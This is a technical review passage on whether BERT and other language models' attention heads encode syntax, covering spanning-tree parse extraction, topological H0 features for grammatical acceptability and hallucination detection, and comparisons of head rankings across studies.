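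Punctuation also affects the size of head 10-8's lead over the chain. It makes up about an eighth of the edges in English PUD, and the chain gets few of them right. In Htut and colleagues' study, the best head for punctuation in uncased BERT attached about 40% of the marks correctly. If head 10-8 did equally well, it would still lead on the remaining edges, but by a smaller margin, with about 48% correct compared with 42% for the chain.

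### Training BERT to parse

Low scores might mean that attention heads can't represent a parse tree. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning multilingual BERT together with a parser, a small network that scores each pair of words as head and dependent. They trained on all 18 treebanks for 20 epochs, then extracted trees from the attention heads as before.

In English the best head's UUAS rose from 47% to 71%, and in Czech from 53% to 78%, so a single head can hold most of a parse tree if the training rewards it. These scores are optimistic because the researchers extracted the trees from the same sentences they used for training. French reached only 45%, Korean and Turkish didn't change, and Japanese fell by three points and Chinese by four.

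The researchers then repeated the training while updating only one part of BERT at a time. In English, training only the queries gave 66%, only the values 64%, and only the keys 53%. The values did better than the keys even though a head's attention weights are computed only from queries and keys. Values can still affect attention in later layers, because they change the head's output, which the next layer uses to compute its queries and keys. When only the values were trained, the best tree in most languages came from a head in the last layer, which is consistent with this indirect effect.

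### Trees that draw on several heads

Limisiewicz and colleagues tested whether several heads together contain a better tree than any one of them. They used uncased BERT-base and measured the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the directed counterpart of UUAS, which counts the words attached to the right parent. These are their results on English PUD:

| Choice of heads | Heads used | UAS |
|---|---|---|
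| Right-branching baseline | – | 35.5 |
| The best single head | 1 | 37.2 |
| One head for each direction | 2 | 36.0 |
| One head for each relation and direction | 15 | 37.4 |
| Four heads for each direction, the same for all relations | 8 | 51.2 |
| Up to four heads for each relation and direction | 48 | 52.0 |

Combining BERT heads chosen for individual dependency relations matches the gold parse barely better than a single head does (fourth row). Almost all the improvement comes from averaging several heads, since eight heads chosen without regard to relation do nearly as well as 48 chosen relation by relation.

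One likely reason is that a head specialised in one relation is reliable only for that relation. The procedure keeps the largest weight for each pair of words across all the relations, so a head that is excellent for determiners also contributes strong links between words that have nothing to do with determiners. Averaging four heads removes most of the weight from a link that only one of them makes. Heads can also divide a relation between them. For adjectives, Limisiewicz and colleagues found one head in layer 3 that works when the noun is at most two words away and another in layer 7 that works when it is farther, as with "stable" in "a stable, green economy".

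Choosing the heads required annotated sentences. With 20 sentences instead of 1,000, the score was 43.6%, still well above that of any single head. Only 21.7% of words had both the right parent and the right label, so the trees also give little information about the kind of relation.

Multilingual BERT's results for other languages are mixed. In French the combined heads scored 48.3%, against a baseline of 34.7%. Even on the more lenient undirected measure, Ravishankar and colleagues' best single French head scored 41%, one point above the chain. The free root accounts for only two or three points of the difference. Multilingual BERT's attention therefore seems to reflect French syntax, in a form that isn't visible in any single head.

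Turkish scored 29.3%, far below its baseline of 38.8%, and Korean scored 28.8% against a baseline of 49.3%. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT was trained on too little text with the verb at the end. The choice of treebank may also matter for Korean, because they chose the heads on one Korean treebank and tested them on another. Ravishankar and colleagues left Korean out of one of their comparisons because its treebanks follow different annotation practices. The single Korean head that beat the chain by nine points was chosen and tested on the same treebank.

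### Averaging over substituted words

Attention may link two words because of their meanings rather than their grammatical roles. Jian and Reddy's *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022 preprint, 2023 conference paper) tries to remove such links by substituting words. In "just thought you'd like to know", for example, "figured" or "knew" could replace "thought" without changing the structure. Attention that follows the structure should survive the change, while attention that depends on the particular word should vary and partly average out.

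1. For each word, BERT proposes replacements of the same part of speech, up to ten in the main experiments.
2. BERT processes each altered sentence, and the program keeps the attention row of the replaced word.
3. The program averages these rows and assembles them, one for each word, into a new attention matrix.
4. Prim's algorithm extracts an undirected maximum spanning tree from that matrix.

In one example, "A witness told police that the victim had attacked the suspect in April", the tree from the original sentence attached "victim" to the "the" before "suspect". With substitutions, it attached "victim" to "attacked", as the gold parse does, and the number of correct edges rose from eight to nine out of twelve.

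The overall gains are small. Jian and Reddy averaged all the heads in a layer, and they chose layer 10 of BERT-base because substitution helped it most on separate validation sentences. Substitution raised that layer's UUAS from 44.3% to 46.4% on English PUD and from 55.7% to 57.6% on Wall Street Journal sentences of at most ten words. Layer 6 scored 44.8% and 57.3% without substitution, so the method beats that layer by only 1.6 and 0.3 points. The PUD sentences averaged 17 words, which suggests that the researchers left out punctuation. If so, the chain would score about 42% on PUD, close to even the best of these PUD results.

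The trees scored 59.0% under Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), compared with 46.4% under UD on the same sentences. SUD makes function words such as prepositions the heads of their phrases. The chain would also score higher under SUD, so word order probably explains part of the difference. But recall for UD's link from a verb to the noun in a prepositional phrase was only 2.3%, which is far too low to be due to noise. The trees consistently connected these phrases to the verb through a word other than the noun.

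Jian and Reddy also tested sentences in which the chain always fails. In "The pilot that the minister likes cooks", the verb "cooks" is next to "likes", but its subject is "pilot". They counted a tree as correct if it linked the verb to the subject or to the subject's article. Substitution raised the success rate from 71.1% to 79.5% for sentences of this type, and from 54.7% to 63.0% for sentences like "The customer that hates the skater swims". This is better evidence of syntax than the overall scores, although the criterion is generous. On seven words, a random tree would contain at least one of the two accepted edges 51% of the time:

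$$\frac{2}{7} + \frac{2}{7} - \frac{3}{49} \approx 0.51$$

The first two terms are the probabilities of the two edges, and the third is the probability that a tree contains both. By that standard, the result for the pilot sentences is strong, while the original score for the customer sentences is hardly above chance.

These experiments averaged whole layers, so they can't show which heads carry the structure. A further test combined substitution with Limisiewicz and colleagues' choice of heads. This raised the UAS from 52.8% to 54.5% and the UUAS from 59.9% to 62.0%, the highest scores in this report on English PUD for trees from the attention of a BERT model not trained to parse. The trees score about seven points lower on UAS, which requires the correct parent, than on UUAS, which ignores direction.

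### Trees from predictions and token vectors

Attention weights aren't the only source of trees. Hoover and colleagues measured how much one word helps a model predict another. They hid a word, such as "bird", and recorded the probability that BERT gave it. They then hid a second word as well, such as "red", and recorded the probability again. The score for the pair is the logarithm of the ratio:

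$$\text{score}(\text{bird}, \text{red}) = \log \frac{p(\text{bird} \mid \text{only "bird" hidden})}{p(\text{bird} \mid \text{"bird" and "red" hidden})}$$

If the probability is 0.20 with "red" visible and 0.05 without it, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The scores for the two directions were added, and a maximum spanning tree was extracted.

The trees reached a UUAS of at most about 0.5, roughly the same as the chain. Hoover and colleagues then tried to improve them by using scores between parts of speech, which should remove the effects of particular words, but these trees reached 0.48 at best. They also tested a smaller network designed to favour hierarchical structure. Its trees scored 0.45 when it was trained to reconstruct gold parse trees as well as to predict words, and 0.44 when it was trained only to predict words. On multilingual PUD, the trees beat the chain by one point in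 English and four in German, but fell below it by seven in Turkish and nine in Korean.

These trees depend on everything the model uses to make a prediction, including any information outside the attention weights, yet they are no closer to the gold parse than the better attention trees. The model may still have learned syntax. Two words can help predict each other because they belong to the same topic or a common phrase, and a verb may be little help in predicting which article comes next.

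More recent work on current models mostly builds trees from the model's token vectors. In March 2026, Sakajo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. After each layer, they measured the distance between every two token vectors, converted it to a similarity, and linked each token to the most similar earlier one. They then measured what share of the connected groups of three, four or five tokens in the tree were also unbroken stretches of text. This share rose towards the middle layers and fell in the later ones. Shuffling the input produced fewer such groups, so the pattern depends on natural word order. In checkpoints of a third model, OLMo 2 7B, small groups appeared earlier in training than larger ones.

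None of this tests syntax directly, because the trees weren't compared with gold parses, and the measure used would be a poor substitute for that comparison. It is the share of connected four-word groups whose words are adjacent in the sentence. The dependency tree for "She saw the red bird" has three such connected groups, and only "saw the red bird" is unbroken, so it scores one third. A chain linking each word to the next scores 1. A model's score could therefore fall as its trees became more like parses.

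Linking each token to an earlier one also limits how well such a tree can match a parse. "Bird" has three gold neighbours, "saw", "the" and "red", all earlier, but it can link to only one. "The" and "red" have no earlier gold neighbours. The best possible tree for this sentence therefore has two of the four gold edges, whatever the model represents. The same limit applies to trees built from the attention of GPT-type models if each token takes an earlier token as its parent. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) applies the method across languages with the same rule, so its trees are also limited in this way.

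*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) projects each word's vector to 64 dimensions with a trained probe, builds a minimum spanning tree from the distances, and compares it with the gold parse by computing the UUAS for all edges and for each relation. It notes that the overall UUAS is the average of the scores for the relations, weighted by how common they are. A table of best heads therefore looks much better than any one tree, because each score in the table may come from a different head, while a single tree's overall score includes the relations it recovers poorly.

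The closest recent counterpart to the BERT studies is Aoyama and Wilcox's *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, which measures attention in the Pythia models and in small GPT-2 models during training. It scores the best head for each relation but doesn't extract spanning trees, so it can't show whether current models have a generalist head. There seem to be no published whole-tree scores for single heads in today's large models.

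### Why whole trees score poorly

BERT may spread syntax over several heads, so that no single tree contains much of it. It may also hold most of its syntactic information outside the attention weights. These two explanations probably account for different parts of the gap.

The main evidence that the extra edges in the combined trees are already in BERT's attention comes from Limisiewicz and colleagues. Their method uses annotated sentences only to choose heads, which amounts to picking at most 96 whole numbers and leaves little room for it to learn grammar from the treebank. Choosing the heads matters as well as combining them, since Jian and Reddy's plain average of a layer's twelve heads gave a UUAS of about 44%, while the chosen heads gave 59.9%. Even the chosen heads miss two gold edges in five, though some of those misses reflect UD's conventions.

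Much more syntax can be recovered from the word vectors than from attention. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered nearly 80% of edges from BERT-base, although part of that score comes from the probe's training on gold parses. In Ravishankar and colleagues' experiments on separate treebanks, a parser that used a fully frozen multilingual BERT attached about as many words correctly as parsers that fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning made the attention trees far more like parses but hardly improved parsing, presumably because the parser could already get what it needed from the vectors.

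Current models can also produce parses as text. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (2025) reports a UAS of 92.0% on English web text for Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to write out dependency trees. The fine-tuning trained only 22 million parameters, compared with about eight billion in the model. This method again depends on supervised training and doesn't show where the model represents syntax, but a low score for an attention tree clearly doesn't indicate how well a model can parse.

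Mareček and Rosa pointed out that beyond the first layer, each token's vector mixes information from several tokens. By layer 9, the vector at "the" in "the red bird" may contain much of BERT's information about the bird. The verb "saw" could then get information about its object by attending to "the", and the tree would contain the edge saw–the, which UUAS counts as an error. A spanning tree labels its vertices with the original words, but in later layers those labels may no longer describe the information the head uses.

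Timkey and Linzen found something similar when they forced GPT-2's four subject–verb heads to attend to the wrong noun and the model still mostly favoured the right subject. One explanation they give is that other parts of the network may carry the same information. The other is that these heads mattered more earlier in training, when they helped the model learn syntax, and that their attention patterns are now a leftover. They couldn't test this because GPT-2's public release has no intermediate checkpoints, but they suggest that the Pythia models would allow it. Using intermediate checkpoints, Aoyama and Wilcox found that the match between attention and gold dependencies rises suddenly early in training, and that performance on a test of grammatical judgement improves afterwards. That order fits the second explanation, though it doesn't establish that the heads caused the improvement.

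## Finding the heads whose H0 features carry information

A head whose tree looks nothing like a parse can still have useful H0 features. Researchers call H0 features informative if they help predict a label, such as whether a sentence is acceptable or whether a person wrote it. The list of informative heads therefore depends on the label, and also on how researchers rank the heads. For BERT, they have mostly ranked them using probing, sentence pairs and correlation.

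In probing, researchers train a separate small classifier on each head's features and test it on new texts. A head is informative if its classifier predicts the labels well. Probing usually requires thousands of labelled texts, but it can detect patterns involving several features at once.

Testing heads on sentence pairs requires no training, but the researchers must know which sentence in each pair is acceptable. For each head, a fixed rule picks the sentence with the lower H0 mean. A head is informative if the rule picks the acceptable sentence much more than half the time. Because the rule uses a single number, it finds only heads in which acceptability shifts that number in a consistent direction.

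Ranking by correlation scores each head by the strongest correlation between any one of its features and the label across a set of labelled sentences. This is quick to compute, but it misses features that are useful only in combination. In small samples it also favours heads whose features correlate with the label by chance. A feature unrelated to the label typically has a correlation of about ±0.1 with 100 sentences and about ±0.01 with 8,500.

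### Human and machine-written text

Kushnareva and colleagues trained a linear classifier on attention features from BERT-base to tell human text from machine text. Their main dataset paired web texts with output from the smallest version of GPT-2, using 20,000 texts of each kind for training and 2,500 for testing. The H0 sum, which they considered the key feature, gave 82% accuracy on its own, compared with 50% for guessing.

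They also tested larger sets of features on two other datasets, with these accuracies in percent:

| Classifier | Web texts and GPT-2 Small | Amazon reviews and GPT-2 XL | News and GROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Barcode features, including loops | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| All attention features | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |

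On the web texts, using the rest of the barcode along with the H0 sum improved the result by only about two points. On the other datasets every method did poorly, including a fully fine-tuned BERT. The 82% therefore applies to one weak generator, with 117 million parameters, and we can infer little from it about text from current models.

Text length might explain part of the result, but it would have the opposite effect to the one seen in the layer 9 head described earlier, where the H0 sum was larger for machine text. GPT-2's texts vary more in length than the human ones, and any text below the 128-token limit has fewer bars, which would make the sum smaller for machine text.

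A second experiment, unlike this one, ranked the heads. Kushnareva and colleagues used SentEval, a collection of tasks that test which linguistic properties a model's internal representations contain. For each head, they trained one classifier on the head's output vectors and another on its topological features, with 25,000 training sentences per task. One task was to predict the depth of a sentence's syntax tree, in seven classes.

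The best heads for depth were in layers 1 to 5 with the output vectors and mostly in layers 5 to 9 with barcode features. The barcode depends only on a head's attention weights, but the head's output can carry syntactic information from earlier layers even if those weights have nothing to do with syntax. This probably explains why the two methods pick out different heads.

Switching to topological features also made many heads much worse at predicting the linguistic properties, and accuracy dropped sharply on most of the tasks about meaning. That makes sense, since a barcode doesn't record which words a sentence contains.

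Longer sentences tend to have deeper parse trees, so a depth classifier could succeed by estimating length. The results give some reason to doubt that length fully explains the classifier's success. Topological features predicted length best in layer 1 and in scattered heads elsewhere, while the best heads for depth were concentrated in the middle layers.

Many different parse trees have the same depth, so an attention head's barcode can predict depth even if the attention head doesn't link any word to its grammatical head.

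### Ranking heads on CoLA

Acceptability is a more direct test of grammar. CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, has 10,657 English sentences from 23 sources in the linguistics literature, each judged acceptable or unacceptable by its original author. For example, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable and "Maryann should leaving" isn't. Of the 1,043 development sentences, 527 come from the same sources as the training sentences (in-domain) and 516 from other sources (out-of-domain).

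About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that accepts everything is right 70% of the time. Studies therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends on the true and false positives (TP and FP) and the true and false negatives (TN and FN):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. Accepting every sentence makes the denominator zero, and the MCC is then set to 0 by convention. Suppose a classifier accepts 60 of 70 acceptable sentences and rejects 15 of 30 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 75%, only five points better than accepting everything, and its MCC is 750/1,984, or 0.38.

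In *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, Kushnareva and colleagues ranked BERT's heads by probing. They first fine-tuned BERT on CoLA, then counted the components and independent loops in each head's graph at six cut-offs. They trained a classifier on each head's counts, ranked the heads by MCC on the training sentences, and trained new classifiers on the best few. They repeated the procedure for film reviews (positive or negative) and text messages (spam or not). These are the MCCs on sentences that played no part in the ranking:

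| Heads used | CoLA, development | CoLA, test | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 0.549 | 0.508 | 0.812 | 0.950 |
| Best 12 | 0.532 | 0.463 | 0.805 | 0.878 |
| Best 3 | 0.452 | 0.456 | 0.799 | 0.809 |
| Best 1 | 0.427 | 0.385 | 0.735 | 0.606 |
| Fine-tuned BERT itself | 0.559 | 0.492 | 0.833 | 0.941 |

Twelve heads do almost as well as all 144 on the CoLA development set, and a single head reaches more than three quarters of the full score. Spam detection depends on more heads. The rankings of heads also differ between tasks, so a head that helps judge grammar may be of little use for judging sentiment.

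The counts include loops, so the ranking doesn't reflect H0 alone. A bigger problem is that the researchers measured BERT's attention after fine-tuning it on the labels. The best heads may therefore be those that learned to encode the labels during fine-tuning, rather than those that already represented grammar.

Cherniavskii and colleagues separated these possibilities by testing BERT both with and without fine-tuning. They trained one classifier on the 144 H0 means and another on a large set of attention features, which also included loops, directed cycles and similarity to standard patterns such as attention to the next token. On the out-of-domain CoLA sentences, the MCCs were:

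| Classifier | BERT without fine-tuning | BERT fine-tuned on CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own sentence vector | 0.082 | 0.536 |
| H0 means | 0.372 | 0.542 |
| All attention features | 0.420 | 0.565 |

Even without fine-tuning, the H0 means contain a fair amount of information about acceptability. The sentence vector is a weak baseline before fine-tuning because BERT hasn't learned to store that information in it. After fine-tuning, the H0 means beat the sentence vector by only 0.006.

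The finding didn't hold for the Italian and Swedish versions of BERT. Without fine-tuning, the H0 means scored 0.055 on the Italian test set and 0.169 on the Swedish one, while the sentence vectors scored 0.140 and 0.188. The Swedish sentences mostly test word choice and word forms, which Cherniavskii and colleagues suggest attention features may not capture.

They also ranked BERT's heads by how well each head's best feature correlated with the labels on the training sentences. Fewer than 40 heads were enough for a satisfactory MCC. Since they used all the attention features, a head could rank highly because of a feature unrelated to H0.

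A further analysis grouped correlated features from the fine-tuned model and estimated each group's influence on the predictions. By far the most influential group contained simple properties of the last layer's graphs, such as the numbers of edges and components, and fine-tuning changes that layer most. One of the weaker groups effectively measured the number of tokens in the sentence, so the classifier made some use of length.

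### Choosing between two sentences with one head

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 types of sentence pair, with 1,000 pairs of each type, and covers 12 grammatical phenomena. In one pair, "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" is acceptable and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" isn't. Cherniavskii and colleagues computed the H0 mean of both sentences in each attention head of BERT-base, without fine-tuning, and took the sentence with the lower mean to be the acceptable one.

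A lower H0 mean indicates more attention on the tree's edges, so the rule assumes that attention is more concentrated there in acceptable sentences. Sentence length has little effect here because the two sentences in most pairs have the same number of tokens.

The best single head overall, [8; 0] (layer 8, head 0), was right on 75.4% of pairs. A majority vote of all 144 heads was right on only 64.8%, while a selected group of heads reached 84.3%. Heads are numbered from 0 and layers probably are too, so [8; 0] is probably the first head of the ninth layer.

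The next table gives the best head for each phenomenon and its accuracy in percent:

| Phenomenon | Best head | Best head's accuracy | [8; 0] | All 144 voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement ("herself" for a woman) | [8; 8] | 94.9 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| Argument structure (which verbs take an object) | [8; 0] | 75.9 | 75.9 | 69.1 |
| Binding (what "himself" can refer to) | [7; 0] | 80.4 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
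| Control and raising ("try to", "seem to") | [8; 0] | 79.2 | 79.2 | 62.6 |
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these books") | [7; 0] | 96.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | [7; 11] | 89.1 | 72.2 | 70.7 |
| Filler–gap (questions and relative clauses) | [9; 7] | 75.9 | 67.3 | 47.3 |
| Irregular forms ("broke", "broken") | [6; 1] | 93.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Island effects (limits on forming questions) | [11; 7] | 70.5 | 70.0 | 49.5 |
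| Negative polarity items ("ever", "any") | [8; 9] | 84.6 | 83.1 | 61.1 |
| Quantifiers ("at least", "more than") | [3; 7] | 81.2 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Subject–verb agreement | [8; 0] | 82.1 | 82.1 | 72.0 |

Ten of the twelve are in layers 6 to 9, roughly where barcode features had best predicted the depth of the syntax tree. Three phenomena share head [8; 0] and two share [7; 0], so an informative head doesn't necessarily specialize in one phenomenon.

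When all 144 heads vote, accuracy is close to chance (50%) for filler–gap constructions, islands and quantifiers. For quantifiers, the best single head is right on 81.2% of pairs. Presumably, the H0 mean has no consistent relation to these kinds of acceptability in most heads, and their votes outnumber those of the few heads where it does.

RoBERTa-base did better, scoring 81.9% with its best single head, [11; 10], 74.3% with all its heads together, and 87.8% with a selected group, just below the human annotators' 88.6%. Cherniavskii and colleagues also tried a second topological score that compares the two sentences' graphs token by token. For BERT, the best head under this score was the same as under the H0 mean for ten of the twelve phenomena, so the choice of head doesn't depend much on the exact formula.

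### What it takes to select the heads

Selecting these heads requires labelled pairs. Cherniavskii and colleagues generated up to 100 pairs outside BLiMP for each of its 67 types and used them to find the best heads. They then built larger groups, starting from single heads and adding two at a time to keep the number of votes odd. At each step they kept up to 40 of the best groups, and they stopped when accuracy on the generated pairs no longer improved. The resulting groups had 9 to 59 heads.

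The procedure also allows either of two scoring rules for each head, probably the one above and its reverse. If so, a head for which the rule above picks the unacceptable sentence 80% of the time is as useful as one for which it picks the acceptable sentence 80% of the time, but telling the two apart requires labelled pairs.

The generated pairs don't overlap with BLiMP, so picking the best of 144 heads doesn't by itself inflate the results. However, the accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they are the highest of five runs. The generated pairs are also of the same types as the test pairs, so the results don't show that these heads would recognise other kinds of grammatical error. Using the best head for each phenomenon also requires knowing which phenomenon a pair tests.

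For some phenomena, very few labels are enough to choose the heads. In experiments with the token-by-token score, groups of BERT heads chosen with one labelled pair per phenomenon were right about 85% of the time on irregular forms and 80% on subject–verb agreement. For quantifiers, accuracy varied by about 10 points with the number of labelled pairs used.

BLiMP is meant to test language models without training on labelled pairs, and Cherniavskii and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may contradict this purpose. In earlier work they cite, choosing the sentence to which BERT-base assigned the higher probability gave the right answer for 84.2% of pairs. The selected heads scored 84.3% using up to 6,700 labelled pairs. H0 features can therefore show where the network encodes information about acceptability, but on this test they are barely more accurate than BERT's own probabilities.

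### A control on CoLA

AlMarri, in November 2026, tested whether H0 features say more about acceptability than simpler measures of the same attention weights. The H0 classifier used the 1,440 barcode features described earlier. Its rival used four numbers per head, or 576 in all:

- how evenly tokens spread their attention, on average
- how much attention tokens give themselves
- the average size of each token's largest weight
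- how much the weights in the two directions differ

Both sets came from one BERT-base model that had been through one round of fine-tuning on CoLA. AlMarri removed duplicates, sentences with conflicting labels and evaluation sentences that also appeared in the training data. That left 521 in-domain and 497 out-of-domain sentences, with these MCCs:

| Classifier | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
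| H0 features | 0.585 | 0.438 |
| Attention statistics | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| BERT | 0.599 | 0.545 |
| Sentence length | 0 | 0 |

Only length did worse than the H0 features. To see how far chance could explain this, AlMarri compared the classifiers on 2,000 random samples of the test sentences, drawn with replacement. Out of domain, the H0 features scored 0.107 below BERT (95% interval: 0.041 to 0.174 below) and 0.070 below the attention statistics (95% interval: 0.140 below to 0.001 above). In domain, both intervals included zero. This is good evidence that BERT did better than the H0 features on unfamiliar sources, but the evidence that the attention statistics did better there is borderline.

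These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The out-of-domain sentences come from only six sources, and one of them supplies 210 of the 497. Resampling individual sentences gives a range of 0.464 to 0.623 for BERT's own MCC, but resampling whole sources widens it to 0.290 to 0.673. AlMarri couldn't repeat this for the H0 features because the records no longer include the predictions made from those features for each sentence.

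The two length-based classifiers accepted every sentence, so length alone was useless to them. Length could still help when combined with other features, and the H0 features contain it.

Because AlMarri did not select heads, the experiment can't show whether some of them have informative barcodes. A linear classifier might miss a few informative heads among 1,440 features. The study also tested only one trained model, with a single fit for each set of features. It does show that researchers who find an informative barcode should check whether something simpler, such as how concentrated the head's attention is, predicts the label equally well. None of the 2021 and 2022 head rankings included that check.

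It is tempting to compare AlMarri's 0.438 with the 0.542 that Cherniavskii and colleagues reported for H0 means on the out-of-domain sentences. Their fine-tuned BERT models scored almost the same (0.545 and 0.536), which makes the gap look like a failure to replicate. But the studies differ in several ways:

| | Cherniavskii and colleagues | AlMarri |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of fine-tuning | 4 | 1 |
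| Combining the two directions | Maximum | Mean |
| H0 features per head | 1 | 10 |
| Out-of-domain sentences | 516 | 497, after filtering |

More fine-tuning might add label information to the attention weights. The maximum and the mean also treat one-way links differently, and ten features per head give a linear classifier more chances to fit noise than one does. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no study has varied them one at a time. The 2022 scores in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* are even harder to compare, because the features include loops and the paper doesn't report results for the out-of-domain development sentences separately.

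### Head selection in current language models

Recent work on larger models selects heads by topology mainly to detect hallucinations, output that is false or that the source material doesn't support. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about a passage or summarise it, and divided the tokens into the prompt, which includes the passage, and the response.

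They score each head with a modified H0 sum. They set all distances between prompt tokens to zero and compute the barcode as usual. The finite bars with non-zero length then correspond to the edges that attach the response to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. The head's score is the sum of these bars' lengths divided by the number of response tokens.

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first puts 0.70 of its attention on a word in the passage, the second puts 0.60 on the first, and all other links are weaker. These two links have lengths 0.30 and 0.40, so the score is (0.30 + 0.40)/2 = 0.35. If the strongest link from either token to the prompt had a weight of 0.20, the score would be (0.80 + 0.40)/2 = 0.60. A high score means that the response is loosely attached to the prompt.

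Bazarova and colleagues rank the heads by how much higher each head's average score is on hallucinated responses than on supported ones. They then average the scores of the top heads, using whichever number of heads, up to ten, works best on a labelled sample of about 100 responses. A sample of 50 works nearly as well, while probing needs far more labelled responses.

Of the 1,024 heads in each model, the same three in Llama 2 7B and the same four in Mistral 7B separated hallucinated from supported responses well on all three datasets the researchers compared. When the researchers instead ranked heads by how evenly each spread its attention, the best heads on one dataset weren't the best on another.

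Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The most often selected heads were frequently among the model's top 25 copiers. When a copying head finds no match, it attends to the first token of the text instead, and Bazarova and colleagues saw more of this in hallucinated responses. The first token is part of the prompt, though, so strong attention to it should lower the score. For the score to rise, links to the first token must usually be weaker than links from a successful match.

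Finding copying heads doesn't require labelled hallucinations, so the researchers tried averaging the scores of the top four. They measured the results by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random hallucinated response scores higher than a random supported one. Guessing gives 0.5. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the copying heads scored 0.89 in Llama 2, compared with 0.90 for the heads chosen with labels, and 0.77 in Mistral, compared with 0.89.

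They also repeated the procedure with the ordinary H0 sum, which is the length of the complete minimum spanning tree, leaving the distances between prompt tokens as they were. On CoQA, the ROC-AUC fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 in Mistral and 0.60 in Llama 2. On MS MARCO, which has longer answers, it fell below 0.4 in both models. Values that far below 0.5 mean that hallucinated responses tended to have shorter trees in the chosen heads, although the method looks for heads where they have longer ones. The useful information was in the edges that attach the response to the prompt, and adding the lengths of the edges within the prompt obscured it.

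Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, applied a similar score to models that write code, using functional tests to label the code as correct or incorrect. They computed six features for each head, four of them topological, and trained a classifier based on decision trees. They found that the 5% of features most important to the classifier were enough to predict whether the code was correct without a significant loss of accuracy.

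In CodeLlama 7B, one of the most useful features was the H0 score of head 17 in layer 1. The H0 scores of head 4 in layer 0 and head 10 in layer 1 each helped distinguish faulty logic from other errors, such as invalid syntax, with a ROC-AUC of 0.66. These heads are at the beginning of the network, while most of the best BERT heads for acceptability are past the middle. The 0.66 is weaker evidence than it looks, because these two scores are among the best of more than 6,000 features and the programs in that experiment answer only 164 different problems.

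The informative heads may differ between model families as well as between tasks. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) compared heads by how widely they spread attention, without using H0. In Llama 3.1 8B, most heads spread attention more widely in hallucinated answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the spread hardly changed, but in most heads each token attended more to itself.

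The topological detector in *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) averages all the heads in a layer, so its results cannot identify individual heads. It tracks how loops appear and disappear from one layer to the next, and uses no H0 features.

The labels in all this recent work mark whether text is factually supported or whether code works. A head that copies words from a passage can be very useful for detecting hallucination without tracking any grammatical relation. No one seems to have published a ranking of a current large model's heads by how well their H0 features predict a grammatical label, so any comparison with known syntactic heads has to rely on the lists for BERT and RoBERTa.

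## Checking whether those heads are the known syntactic heads

No published study seems to have scored every head of one model both for how informative its H0 features are and for how well its links match a parse. The next best evidence comes from comparing the separate lists of syntactic heads and topologically informative heads that researchers have published for BERT. In BERT without fine-tuning, both kinds lie mostly in the same layers, but the lists share no more heads than we would expect by chance from two lists that favour the same layers.

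### The list of syntactic heads

Clark and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on Wall Street Journal text. They used each word's strongest link, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP], and compared it with the positional baseline. These are the best heads for each relation, with accuracies in percent and the largest leads over the baseline first:

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Baseline |
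|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary ("*was* seen") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Clausal complement ("said *he left*") | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 |
| Clause marker ("*that* he left") | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Other auxiliary ("*has* seen") | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 |
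| Adverbial modifier | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 |
| Verb particle ("gave *up*") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Adjectival modifier | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Preposition | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |

Nine heads cover all 14 relations. Seven of them beat the baseline by at least 10 points on at least one relation, and four of those seven are in layer 8. The best head for syntax as a whole, 7-6, attached only 34.5% of words correctly, compared with 26.3% for the right-branching tree.

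The table leaves out any head that came a close second, so BERT may have many more syntactic heads than it lists. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) describes single relations split across many heads, as well as many heads with the same function. It places BERT's syntactic heads in layers 4 to 8, and lists a translation model in which 15% to 19% of heads were syntactic. If BERT had a similar share, ten heads chosen at random would include about one or two syntactic ones.

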